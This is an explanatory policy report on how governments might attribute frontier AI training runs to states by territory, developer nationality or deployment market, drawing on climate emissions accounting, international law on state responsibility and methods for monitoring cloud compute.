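# Attributing frontier AI development to states by territory, company nationality or deployment market

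## What it means to attribute AI development to a state

Attributing AI development to a state means deciding which country the development counts towards. The question arises when governments promise to limit, test or report the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A company building such a model may have its headquarters in one country, rent its computers in another and find most of its customers in a third, so a government making such a promise has to say which development it covers. It can go by where the computers are, the nationality of the company or the market where people use the product, and these criteria often give different answers.

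### The companies behind a frontier model

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, divides the work into stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adapts the model to particular uses, with less computation and a lot of human labour. Developers then add other software to the model, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful requests, and put it on sale. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

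A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model's weights. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

The developer is the company whose staff design the model and direct the training. It may be a subsidiary, owned through a chain of companies by an ultimate parent. The chips are in a data centre, whose operator is often a separate company that rents out computing capacity. The chips may belong to the operator, the developer or another party. Epoch AI, a research group, has one set of estimates for how much AI computing exists and who owns it, and another for who uses it (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Users mostly reach the model over the internet, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

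Each of these parties can be in a different country, because little besides data has to cross a border. Engineers can start and monitor a training run from another continent. The finished weights are a computer file, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes moving a model between jurisdictions as trivial.

Foreign companies often operate local data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in projects that reportedly involved AI. Host-country operators, excluding Chinese firms, accounted for 11%. These figures are rough because investment is only a proxy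 for computing power, data on China are limited, and 36% of the investment has no identified operator. Still, the error would have to be very large for foreign operation to be unusual.

### Pledges and the three attribution rules

A national pledge is a government's public promise about AI development in its country, for example that no training run above a set number of FLOP will start without an outside safety test. A government may make the pledge alone or as part of an agreement in which several governments make the same promise.

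Such a promise is ambiguous unless it defines "in its country". Suppose a company skips the test and trains a model on rented chips abroad. Its home government can say that nothing forbidden happened on its territory, and the government abroad can say that a foreign company's model is not its responsibility, so both have kept the promise as they understood it. An attribution rule removes this ambiguity by specifying in advance which state a training run, company or model counts towards.

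The territorial rule counts a training run towards the state where the computation takes place (the host state). The nationality rule counts development towards the state the developing firm belongs to (its home state). The market rule counts a model towards each state where the firm offers it to users (its market states).

People already use all three criteria, usually without saying so. Maps of the world's computing power mostly go by location and, as Richardson and colleagues complain, often treat location as control. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, go by headquarters. They class France as having no frontier developer because the French company Mistral AI has, on outside estimates, trained nothing above the threshold they borrow from Californian law. An American firm's training run in a French data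 centre would not change that. California's AI statutes tend to go by market. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they apply based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered, and one of them covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users.

What a state counts also depends on the rule. It can add up FLOP and publish a total under the territorial or nationality rule, while the market rule produces something closer to a list of products.

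### An example with five states

A developer has an ultimate parent company in state A and a subsidiary in state B. The subsidiary trains a model with 5×10^26 FLOP in state C. A company from state D runs the data centre there and owns the chips. The developer then sells users in state E access to the model.

The size is realistic. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from the American company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so newer runs have probably used more. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

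| State | Link to the model | Attribution rule that leads there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the ultimate parent | Nationality rule, if the test is ultimate control |
| B | Home of the subsidiary that does the training | Nationality rule, if the test is place of registration |
| C | Site of the computation | Territorial rule |
| D | Home of the data-centre operator and chip owner | None |
| E | Home of the users | Market rule |

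The nationality rule can lead to A or B, depending on how a firm's nationality is defined. This report treats A as the home state where that choice does not affect the conclusion. None of the rules attributes the run to D, although the company from D could end it in an afternoon by switching off the machines.

### Accounting, jurisdiction and responsibility

Saying that a model is "state A's" can mean that it counts toward A's total, that A may regulate it, or that A is legally responsible for it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much of the disagreement about attribution.

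Accounting means recording quantities under the states they are attributed to. Governments do this for greenhouse gases, since the United Nations climate convention requires every party to publish a national inventory of emissions. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* lists this duty among the binding ones. In the example, accounting determines which state's column the run's 5×10^26 FLOP goes in. If the columns are meant to add up to a world total, entering the same run in full under two states is a mistake. All three attribution rules are accounting rules, and an entry in a state's column does not imply that the state had power over the run or did anything wrong.

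Jurisdiction concerns who may make rules for the activity and who can enforce them, and it commonly overlaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers which law an AI system should follow in operation. It lists as candidates the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are located, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are located. Richardson and colleagues set out the two principles of international law that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Under these principles, all five states can have valid claims at once: C over the computation, A over the parent, B over the subsidiary, D over the operator,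 and E, at least arguably, over conduct that has substantial effects on its territory.

A state can have a good claim to AI development without controlling it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish prescribing a rule for a foreign developer from enforcing it. A small state can usually only prescribe the rule, because the responsible people and the company's assets are out of its reach, although it can reach local businesses that build on the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about domestic regulation of deployed models. The regulator has direct authority over deployers and users only inside its territory, and it binds foreign providers only when they sell into or operate within that territory.

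So the five governments have very different powers. C can send inspectors into the building. A can fine the parent, B can act against the subsidiary, and D can order its company to refuse the job. E can keep the product out or punish local firms that use it, but it cannot stop the training. If E adopted the market rule for a pledge to limit training, a run that it could not have prevented would count against it. The same run would not count against D, which has real power over it. An attribution rule that ignores enforcement can therefore assign runs to states neatly while doing very little to limit training.

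Legal responsibility concerns which state has committed a wrong and owes a remedy. Lawyers also use the word "attribution" in this context. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, had to clarify the term in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 because participants were using it in different senses. Climate scientists use it to mean weighing the causes of an event, while in the law of state responsibility it means attaching an act or omission to a state.

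The usual starting point for the law of state responsibility is the set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. In its commentary, the Commission rejected the idea that a state is responsible for the conduct of every company linked to it by nationality or incorporation. It wanted to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to recognise that private people act on their own account. As a general rule, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of those who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

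That last condition is hard to meet. The Commission's leading illustration is Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington financed and supported. The Court held that even heavy subsidies and general dependence did not make all the rebels' conduct attributable to the United States, which would have needed effective control of the particular operations. Similarly, a company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns the company, but it is if the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about the specific result. By this reasoning, a government is not responsible for an AI developer's training runs just because it subsidises the developer or holds shares in it, but it would be responsible for a run it ordered.

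In the five-state example, then, probably no state is responsible for the training as such. A's total may include the run under the nationality rule, and A may be entitled to regulate it, but neither makes the run an act of A. States can agree otherwise, because the Commission expressly leaves room for a specific undertaking or guarantee. A treaty could make each home state responsible for whatever its developers do, though governments may well be reluctant to sign one.

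### The duty to regulate private firms

A state may be responsible for allowing a private act even when it is not responsible for the act itself. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure, but it is responsible for any failure to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Lawyers call the standard of care in such cases due diligence.

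The International Court of Justice gave its current statement of the duty in its 2025 climate opinion. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory, or under its jurisdiction, from causing significant environmental damage to other states. The state needs legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, with enough vigilance to make them work, and its rules must bind private as well as public operators. How much a state must do depends on its capabilities, the available science and technology, and current international standards, and it must do more as the harm becomes more probable and more serious. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects this one to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges supported it (*ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*).

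Some participants had argued that private actors' greenhouse gas emissions are not attributable to states. The Court answered that the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate, so the question of attributing private conduct to the state "does not arise". It also considered both ends of the supply chain, production and consumption. Several states can therefore be in breach over the same emissions, each for its own omission, and an injured state can pursue each of them separately without first dividing the emissions among them. By the same logic, in the five-state example, C could be at fault for leaving the data centre unsupervised and A for leaving the parent unregulated, regardless of which of them the 5×10^26 FLOP is assigned to.

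It is uncertain whether the Court's reasoning carries over to AI, because the opinion concerns the climate and describes a duty to prevent environmental harm. Extending it has some support. The Court traced the duty to older and broader principles, including the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. McGill University's *With Due Diligence* also applies the reasoning outside environmental law, to private activity in space. However, the duty arises only where there is a risk of significant harm. The Court could rely on decades of scientific assessment of the climate, but there is much less evidence about the dangers of a given training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about how most advanced models are developed and safeguarded. Due diligence therefore seems a fair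 argument for some supervision of frontier training by the states able to provide it, but a weak argument for any particular limit in FLOP.

A pledge can strengthen the duty if it forms part of a treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, governments set their own climate targets, but the International Court of Justice held that they must make best efforts to achieve them. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the Court said the duty to take domestic measures also covers the activities of private actors. A frontier AI treaty with similar wording would require each government to make best efforts to get its developers to comply, but not to guarantee that they do. The attribution rule would then have legal consequences too, because it would determine which training runs, firms or models those efforts had to cover.

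## How climate accounting divides emissions between producers and consumers

A country's greenhouse gas total depends on whether it counts the emissions from its own factories or those from making what its residents buy. Climate negotiators and economists have argued over this choice since the 1990s, and attributing AI development to states poses a similar problem.

### Territorial and consumption-based emissions

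Territorial accounting, also called production-based accounting, counts emissions in the country where they enter the atmosphere. Official inventories under the United Nations climate convention use this method. Governments follow guidelines from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and calculate most of the total from energy statistics, multiplying the tonnes of each fuel burned in the country by the carbon dioxide (CO2) that a tonne of it emits. Road transport is an exception, because inventories assign its emissions to the country where the driver bought the fuel (UNFCCC, 1996). Emissions from fuel bought in Luxembourg and burned in Germany therefore count as Luxembourg's.

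Consumption-based accounting counts emissions in the country where people use the goods and services. Our World in Data (2025), a research and data website, calculates it with the standard formula:

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions embodied in exports + emissions embodied in imports

A product's embodied emissions are those from making it, including those from producing its materials and generating the electricity used.

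In a simple example, two countries, P and Q, trade only with each other. P emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year, including 30 million from making goods for Q. Q emits 50 million tonnes, including 10 million from making goods for P.

| Million tonnes of CO2 | Territorial | Embodied in exports | Embodied in imports | Consumption-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Q | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
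| World | 150 | 40 | 40 | 150 |

Counting emissions by producer or by consumer gives the same world total, because one country's exports are another's imports. *CO2 embodied in trade* (2021) treats this equality as true by definition, but it holds only if both countries use the same method.

### What Davis and Caldeira found

The emissions embodied in traded goods are difficult to calculate. A car that P sells to Q contains steel, the steelworks used electricity, and the power station may have used equipment from Q. Economists trace these chains with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry.

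Let *x* be the output of every industry, *y* the purchases of final consumers, and *A* the table of inputs that each industry needs per unit of its output. Output has to cover the inputs and the final purchases, so *x* = *Ax* + *y*, which gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In an economy with a single industry that uses 20 cents of its own product per euro of output, one euro of final sales takes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 euros of output. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per unit, *e*, and adding the results gives the total emissions behind the purchases, *e*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*. A country's consumption-based emissions are the result when *y* includes only that country's purchases, wherever the goods were made.

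In *Consumption-based accounting of CO2 emissions* (2010), Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira calculated consumption-based emissions worldwide, using 2004 data on 57 industries in 113 countries and regions. They found that 23% of global CO2 emissions, or 6.2 billion tonnes, came from producing goods and services that were traded internationally, mostly exports from China and other emerging economies to richer ones. On net, China exported 22.5% of the emissions produced on its territory. Net imports made up 10.8% of the United States' consumption-based emissions, or 2.4 tonnes per person. In Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, the United Kingdom and France, more than 30% of consumption-based emissions were imported, and net imports exceeded 4 tonnes per person for many Europeans.

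The imbalance has shrunk since then. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* puts China's net exports of emissions at 14% of its domestic emissions and American net imports at 7.7% of domestic emissions. Davis and Caldeira's 10.8% for the United States would be about 12% on the same basis. Part of the change came between 2007 and 2012, when the emissions embodied in China's exports fell. *Chinese CO2 emission flows have reversed since the global financial crisis* (2017) attributes this fall mainly to more efficient industries and changes in the structure of production. It also reports that developing countries became the main destination for China's exported emissions.

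Chinese consumers also buy far more than they used to. Ritchie (2025) reports in *Per capita CO₂ emission in China now match those in the UK* that emissions per person in the United Kingdom were about six times China's in the 1990s, but that by 2022 the two were level even after adjusting for trade. China's territorial emissions per person are now well above the UK's. Switching the official accounts to consumption would therefore still help China, though by less than it would have in 2004.

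### Arguments for each method

The main argument for territorial accounting is that it gives each government a total it can change. P's government can close or tax P's coal plants, and Q's government cannot. Territorial accounting also credits the country that makes the cuts. Suppose P re-equips its export factories and halves the 30 million tonnes they emit. P's territorial total falls from 100 million to 85 million. Under consumption-based accounting, P's total stays at 80 million and Q's falls from 70 million to 55 million, even though P paid for the new equipment.

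Supporters of consumption-based accounting reply that buyers have influence too. *Towards a unified carbon accounting landscape* (2024) notes that buyers can help suppliers improve their products or replace them with lower-impact ones. That is plausible for a large company with a few suppliers it knows well, but less so for a government whose residents buy millions of products from factories it has no right to inspect.

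Consumption-based accounting captures carbon leakage, in which a climate policy in one country raises emissions in another, better than territorial accounting does. Suppose, using the original figures, that Q's new carbon tax closes a plant that emitted 20 million tonnes to supply Q's own customers. They now buy the same goods from P, whose older plants emit 25 million tonnes to make them. Q's territorial total falls from 50 million to 30 million tonnes, which makes the policy look successful even though world emissions have risen by 5 million. Q's consumption-based total rises from 70 million to 75 million, matching the increase in world emissions.

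However, a large net import of emissions does not prove leakage. Companies moved production to China for many reasons, including cheap labour, and many would have moved even if Europe had had no climate policy. If P's plants had been cleaner than Q's, the same move would have reduced world emissions, and Q would still have become a larger importer. Davis and Caldeira claimed only that their figures demonstrated the potential for leakage, not how much had occurred.

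Another argument assigns emissions to whoever benefits from the production that causes them. Both countries benefit here. Q's residents drive the cars, while P's workers earned wages from making them, its shareholders earned profits and its treasury collected taxes. The argument therefore supports assigning some of the emissions to each country, but it does not determine how to divide them. P may also have chosen coal when it could have built something cleaner, which is a separate reason to assign emissions to it.

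The fairness argument is stronger, at least historically. Under territorial accounting, a rich country can lower its total by letting heavy industry move to a poorer country and importing the products, and the poorer country then looks like the polluter. One answer is to adjust the targets rather than the accounts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for industrialised countries at different percentages, and negotiators could in principle give a steel exporter a looser limit than an importer. They would have to agree on how much looser, and they would need the consumption-based figures to do that.

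Territorial inventories rest on better data than consumption-based accounts, though the gap has narrowed. A government can compile a territorial inventory from its own records, whereas a consumption-based account also needs trade statistics, input-output tables and emission intensities for its trading partners. An error in one country's table affects the results for every country that buys from it. Coverage is now good, however. The Our World in Data (2026) series runs to 2025, and countries without adequate trade data make up only about 3% of the global total.

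### Shared, income-based and extraction-based accounting

If producers and consumers are both responsible for emissions, the emissions can be divided between them. An even split would give P 90 million tonnes and Q 60 million, and the world total would still be 150 million. However, the ratio is hard to justify. Manfred Lenzen and colleagues, in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2007), proposed that each company along a supply chain keep a share of the emissions that depends on how much value it adds, and pass the rest on to its customers.

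Income-based accounting assigns emissions to the countries where people earned income by making them possible. If a mining company sells coal to a foreign power station, some of the power station's emissions count towards the country where the miners and shareholders received their income. Extraction-based accounting assigns emissions to the country where the fuel was extracted, which would greatly increase the totals of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Australia. It would also shift more emissions between countries than consumption-based accounting does. In *The supply chain of CO2 emissions* (2011), Davis, Glen Peters and Caldeira found that fossil fuels traded between countries accounted for 37% of global emissions, compared with 23% for emissions embodied in traded goods.

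### Why the official inventories stayed territorial

The climate convention's negotiators considered a form of consumption-based accounting for electricity early on. In the mid-1990s Norway got more than 99% of its power from hydroelectric dams, while Denmark got about 97% from thermal plants, many of which burned coal. Norway and Sweden exported electricity in wet years and imported it in dry ones. In a dry winter, Danish power stations burned coal to supply Norwegian homes, which raised the question of whose national inventory should include the emissions.

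A 1996 UNFCCC paper compared two ways to assign emissions from electricity traded between countries. One was to count them all in the country that generated the electricity. Governments could then use fuel data they already collected and an existing IPCC method, and would not have to negotiate with their neighbours. But the consuming country would not account for emissions from the imported power it used, and the exporter could find its target harder to meet.

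If the consuming country counted the emissions from imported electricity, it would have to get the figures from the exporter, because it would have no obvious way to estimate them. The two governments would then have to agree on how to treat power line losses and trades among three or more countries, and whether to calculate emissions for each trade or use annual totals. They would also have to agree on which power stations supplied the exports. If a country runs nuclear plants all day and starts a coal plant only when foreign demand rises, the average emissions per unit of its electricity understate the emissions the exports caused.

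Electricity should be one of the easier cases, because it is a single product carried by a few metered cables. Clothes and machinery are much harder. The negotiators also had a political reason not to change the accounts. Kyoto's limits applied to national totals, and a government will hesitate to accept a binding limit on a total that rises whenever a foreign supplier burns more coal. Consumption-based accounts have therefore remained mostly a research tool. *Data supplement to the Global Carbon Budget 2025*, from the international network of scientists called the Global Carbon Project, includes tables for both kinds of account.

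A government can act on imported emissions without counting them in its inventory. The European Union does so through a border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (Regulation 2023/956). European heavy industry must hold permits for its emissions and buys some of them on a market. The levy adds a matching charge to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity imported since January 2026. Importers report the emissions embodied in these goods and must buy certificates to cover them, at a price that follows the permit market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of production.

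When a Turkish steelworks sells to Germany, its emissions stay in Turkey's inventory and Germany's inventory does not change. Yet the steelworks now has a reason to emit less, and a German competitor has less reason to move to Turkey. The EU has therefore addressed part of the leakage problem without changing which country counts the emissions. It still needs reliable figures from foreign factories, a difficulty the secretariat identified in 1996, but it can limit the effort to a few products with high emissions.

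### Shipping and aviation fuel

Territorial accounting cannot assign the emissions of a ship in the middle of the Atlantic to a country, because they occur in no country's territory. International shipping and aviation each produced about 2% of global CO2 emissions in 1990. At their first conference, in 1995, the convention's parties asked how to allocate and control these emissions, and the secretariat presented eight options the following year. The table lists the main difficulties with these options, according to UNFCCC (1996).

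| Emissions count towards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| No state; they go in a separate category | Someone still has to take responsibility for controlling them |
| All states, in proportion to their national emissions | Distorts the totals of some countries, such as landlocked ones |
| The state where the fuel is sold | Ships and aircraft can take on fuel elsewhere to avoid a tax |
| The state of the transport company, of registration or of the operator | May not reflect who benefits; company links can be complicated |
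| The state of departure or arrival, or both | States would have to share data, and no method existed |
| The state where the passengers or cargo start or finish, or both | No system existed for collecting the data |
| The state the passengers come from or the cargo's owner belongs to | Costly detail; cargo can change owners on the way |
| The state in whose national space the emissions occur | Misses emissions in and above international waters |

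Counting emissions by fuel sales had the best data, but it would have assigned high emissions to countries with busy ports. The Netherlands reported 40.6 million tonnes of CO2 from international ship and aircraft fuel in 1990, about twice the British figure. This method also offered governments little control, since ship operators can choose where to refuel.

For shipping, the secretariat thought counting by the company's nationality was the only version of the owner-and-operator option that gave national policy a real chance of affecting emissions. The country of registration often had little to do with running the ship. But a company's nationality was hard to determine. A company in one country might own a ship and itself belong to companies in other countries, while the ship's registration, managers and crew agency were each somewhere else again. The developer in the five-state example,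 with its parent, subsidiary and rented data centre, presents a similar problem.

The negotiators dropped the proportional split, the cargo owner's or passenger's country, and national space. They kept the other options for further work but failed to choose one, according to an IPCC report on aviation available from the environmental centre GRID-Arendal. The Kyoto Protocol left the question open and required industrialised countries to limit these emissions by working through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

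The interim arrangement became permanent. Governments calculate the emissions from this fuel but report them separately from their national totals. According to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, the industrialised countries' commitments under the convention and the Kyoto Protocol therefore do not apply to these emissions.

This lasted because every other option would have added to some governments' totals, and those governments could object, whereas leaving the emissions unallocated added to nobody's. The subject is still on the agenda three decades later. At the November 2024 talks, the draft conclusions in UNFCCC's *Compilation of views of Parties on possible elements of draft conclusions* (2024) had square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed, even around the statement that discussion had continued. *Bonn Highlights* (Bansard,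 Eni-ibukun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subject was again scheduled for informal consultations in June 2026.

Shipping emissions can be measured without an allocation. Nearly 30,000 ships reported burning 223 million tonnes of fuel in 2024, according to IMO (2026), which corresponds to roughly 700 million tonnes of CO2. Regulation does not strictly need an allocation either, because an agency can set rules for ships directly. In April 2025, IMO members approved the agency's draft of a worldwide fuel standard with a price on excess emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

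In December 2026 the members again failed to adopt it and turned to a weaker outline. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) gives 2029 as the date the new rules would enter into force and 2030 as the start of the first compliance period. Shipping accounts for around 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

The EU has adopted something close to the departure-and-arrival option. Since 2024, its permit market has covered half the emissions from voyages between EU ports and ports outside the EU. This suggests that the data problems of 1996 were solvable. However, a second government could charge for the same voyage, and Gao reports that this is why the shipowners' association wants global rules to replace regional charges.

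### Where the comparison with AI holds

Territorial accounting corresponds to the territorial rule for AI, and consumption-based accounting is closest to the market rule. The nationality rule has no counterpart in ordinary emissions inventories, which count emissions from a German company's factory in Poland as Polish. Negotiators seriously considered company nationality only for ships and aircraft, whose emissions could not be assigned by location. AI development is easier to assign this way because a data centre is normally in some state, although a training run that uses data centres in different states raises the question of how to split it between them.

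The concept of leakage applies well to AI. If a state limits training on its territory and its developers rent chips abroad, its territorial total falls while the same models get built. The market rule would reveal this if the developers still sold the models at home, just as Q's consumption-based total rose when its plant closed. The AI equivalent of the border levy is a safety test that a market state requires as a condition of sale. The state can require the test without counting the foreign training run as its own, but it will depend on the developer or the host state for information, much as a European importer depends on the steelworks.

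The treatment of shipping emissions shows the risk of postponing difficult cases. If governments put training runs of uncertain nationality or location into a separate category, every government to which a run might be attributed will have a reason to keep it there.

Consumption-based accounting can reassign a tonne of steel's emissions from the producer to the buyer because the steel goes into one car, which one household buys. The comparison with AI fails because a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and offer it everywhere at once. If a developer uses 5×10^26 FLOP to train a model and sells access in 40 countries, the market rule counts the whole training run in each country. The entries add up to 2×10^28 FLOP, forty times the computation that took place.

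Dividing the training run among the markets would make the national totals add up correctly but create other problems. With equal shares, each of the 40 countries would record 1.25×10^25 FLOP, which is below a reporting threshold of 10^26 even though the whole run is well above it. If the developer then started selling in a forty-first country, the other countries' shares would fall, although the model and its training had not changed. Shares based on revenue or usage would keep shifting for as long as the model was on sale. Running a finished model is more like burning fuel, because each answer takes computation that nobody can use again. Governments could therefore divide that computation among the users' countries without these problems.

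A global total is also less informative for training computation than for emissions. A tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming wherever it is emitted, so warming depends on the global total, and an inventory that misses 3% of emissions still covers nearly all of the problem. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP use as much computation as one run of 10^26, but they would not normally produce a model as capable. If a pledge is meant to control capability, its accounts could include 97% of the world's training computation and still omit the run that matters most.

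## Counting training runs on a state's territory

The territorial rule attributes a training run to the state where the chips are located during the run. Its main attraction is that the host state physically controls the machines.

### What the rule counts

Chips count towards a state's total only if they are on its territory and in use for the training run. It doesn't matter who owns the chips, where their electricity is generated, where the developer stores its data or where its engineers work.

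The rule sets no minimum size for the training runs it counts, so a pledge has to set one. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10^26.

A government also has to decide which computation to count. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Both methods change the weights, so both should count whenever the change is substantial. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, and this should count too because the new weights depend on those attempts.

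A state has to add together the compute used in each stage of a model's training. Suppose a pledge covers runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then uses 3×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning in the same data centre. Each stage is below the threshold if counted as a separate run, but the total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP. If the stages take place in different countries, the governments also have to share their figures.

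Adding up the computation from every training stage causes trouble for small companies. A company that uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 5×10^26 FLOP to build has done about one part in 500,000 of the work, yet the model's total is far above the threshold. A workable pledge therefore needs a second, much lower threshold for the added computation, so that changes below it do not count as substantial.

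Even a careful total of training FLOP leaves some loopholes. Ansari mentions two that involve little or no extra training: a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or use more computation on each answer after training. Any FLOP threshold has these weaknesses, whichever state the FLOP count towards.

### The argument from physical control

The case for the territorial rule has three premises and a conclusion:

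1. A state can inspect a building on its territory, cut off the electricity and seize the equipment.
2. A data centre big enough for frontier training is too big to hide.
3. Every computation takes place somewhere, so there is always a host state.
4. Therefore, the host state is better placed than any other to keep a promise about the computation.

The host state has real power over the machines. Ansari rates physical inspection as feasible today, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, which leaves months to act. But this power weakens as the run goes on, because developers regularly save copies of the weights to protect against hardware faults, and they can send those copies abroad. If police stopped the run on day 140, the developer would lose a few days' work and could finish the model elsewhere.

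Once the training run ends and the weights leave the country, the host state has no control over the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the building closely. That would preserve the host's control, but the developer would have to serve its users from that data centre, and many developers would look for a less demanding host.

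Large data centres are easy to find unless someone is trying to hide them. A site with 100,000 chips, each drawing about a kilowatt including cooling, needs 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, so the grid company will know about it. Infrared imaging can pick up the heat. Training runs for older models were far less conspicuous. Ansari estimates that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used around 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts.

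A strict limit would give developers a reason to become less conspicuous again. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about evasion by governments. They expect violators of a ban on large runs to spread the work over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. One such site would need about eight years to match Grok 4's training run, but twenty could in principle do it in 145 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips, which come from a few factories, than search for secret buildings.

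Every computation has a physical location, although a training run can have several if the developer links data centres in different states. The location can be hard to prove to an outsider, as the copyright cases show.

How well the host state can keep a promise about training runs on its territory depends on what it promised. It is well placed to enforce a cap on FLOP, because it can stop the machines. It is less well placed to keep a promise about testing or reporting, because the engineers who know what data went into the model and how it did in early tests may work in another country, as may the executives who decide on the next run. The host can make an outside safety test a condition of using the machines, but its officials may be unable to question staff abroad.

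### What a host can know about a tenant's workload

Cloud customers normally keep their code and data private, so the host government, and even the company running the data centre, may not know what a customer is using the chips for. However, because the cloud firm has to bill its customers, it has records of the type of chip, the hours of use, the connections between chips, and the power and network traffic.

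A customer's chip-hours alone are a good guide to how much computation they could have done. A chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second does 1.44×10^18 in an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A customer who has used a tenth of that cannot be near the threshold, whatever code they ran. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud firms to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data.

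A customer with 70 million chip-hours may be using them to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. Software can help distinguish the two. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If training is rare, however, most of the jobs flagged can still be false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. A regulator could tolerate this, since a few questions to the customer would clear up most of the false alarms.

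Through customer identification, the host state would learn who is behind an account, who the owners are and what the stated purpose is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud firms to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A customer can get round such checks by dividing the work among several cloud firms. A host state can counter this within its territory by making every cloud firm there report to the same office.

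| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms' billing and technical records | Usable now | Each firm sees only its own customers |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work |
| Customer identification | Near-term | Customers can split their work |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
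| Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes many staff and is not continuous |
| Cutting off a customer's access | Usable now | Does not work on developers with their own data centres |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Metering on the chip would reduce the need to trust the cloud firm. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations, but engineers built them for debugging. Someone with access to the chip's firmware could tamper with these counters. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Even if work began immediately, host states would have to wait until at least 2032.

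How much this delay matters depends on who is checking whom. A host state checking a commercial tenant can send inspectors, get court orders and switch off the power, so billing records and customer identification would probably be enough to catch most large runs. Other governments checking the host are in a much weaker position, because the host may be helping the tenant hide the run. Scher and Thiergart judge that most methods for checking a host need years of research, though inspections could start at once if the host allowed them.

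### How courts treat the place of training

Copyright law offers some evidence of how courts treat where a model is trained, because training usually involves copying and each country's copyright law generally covers only copying on its territory.

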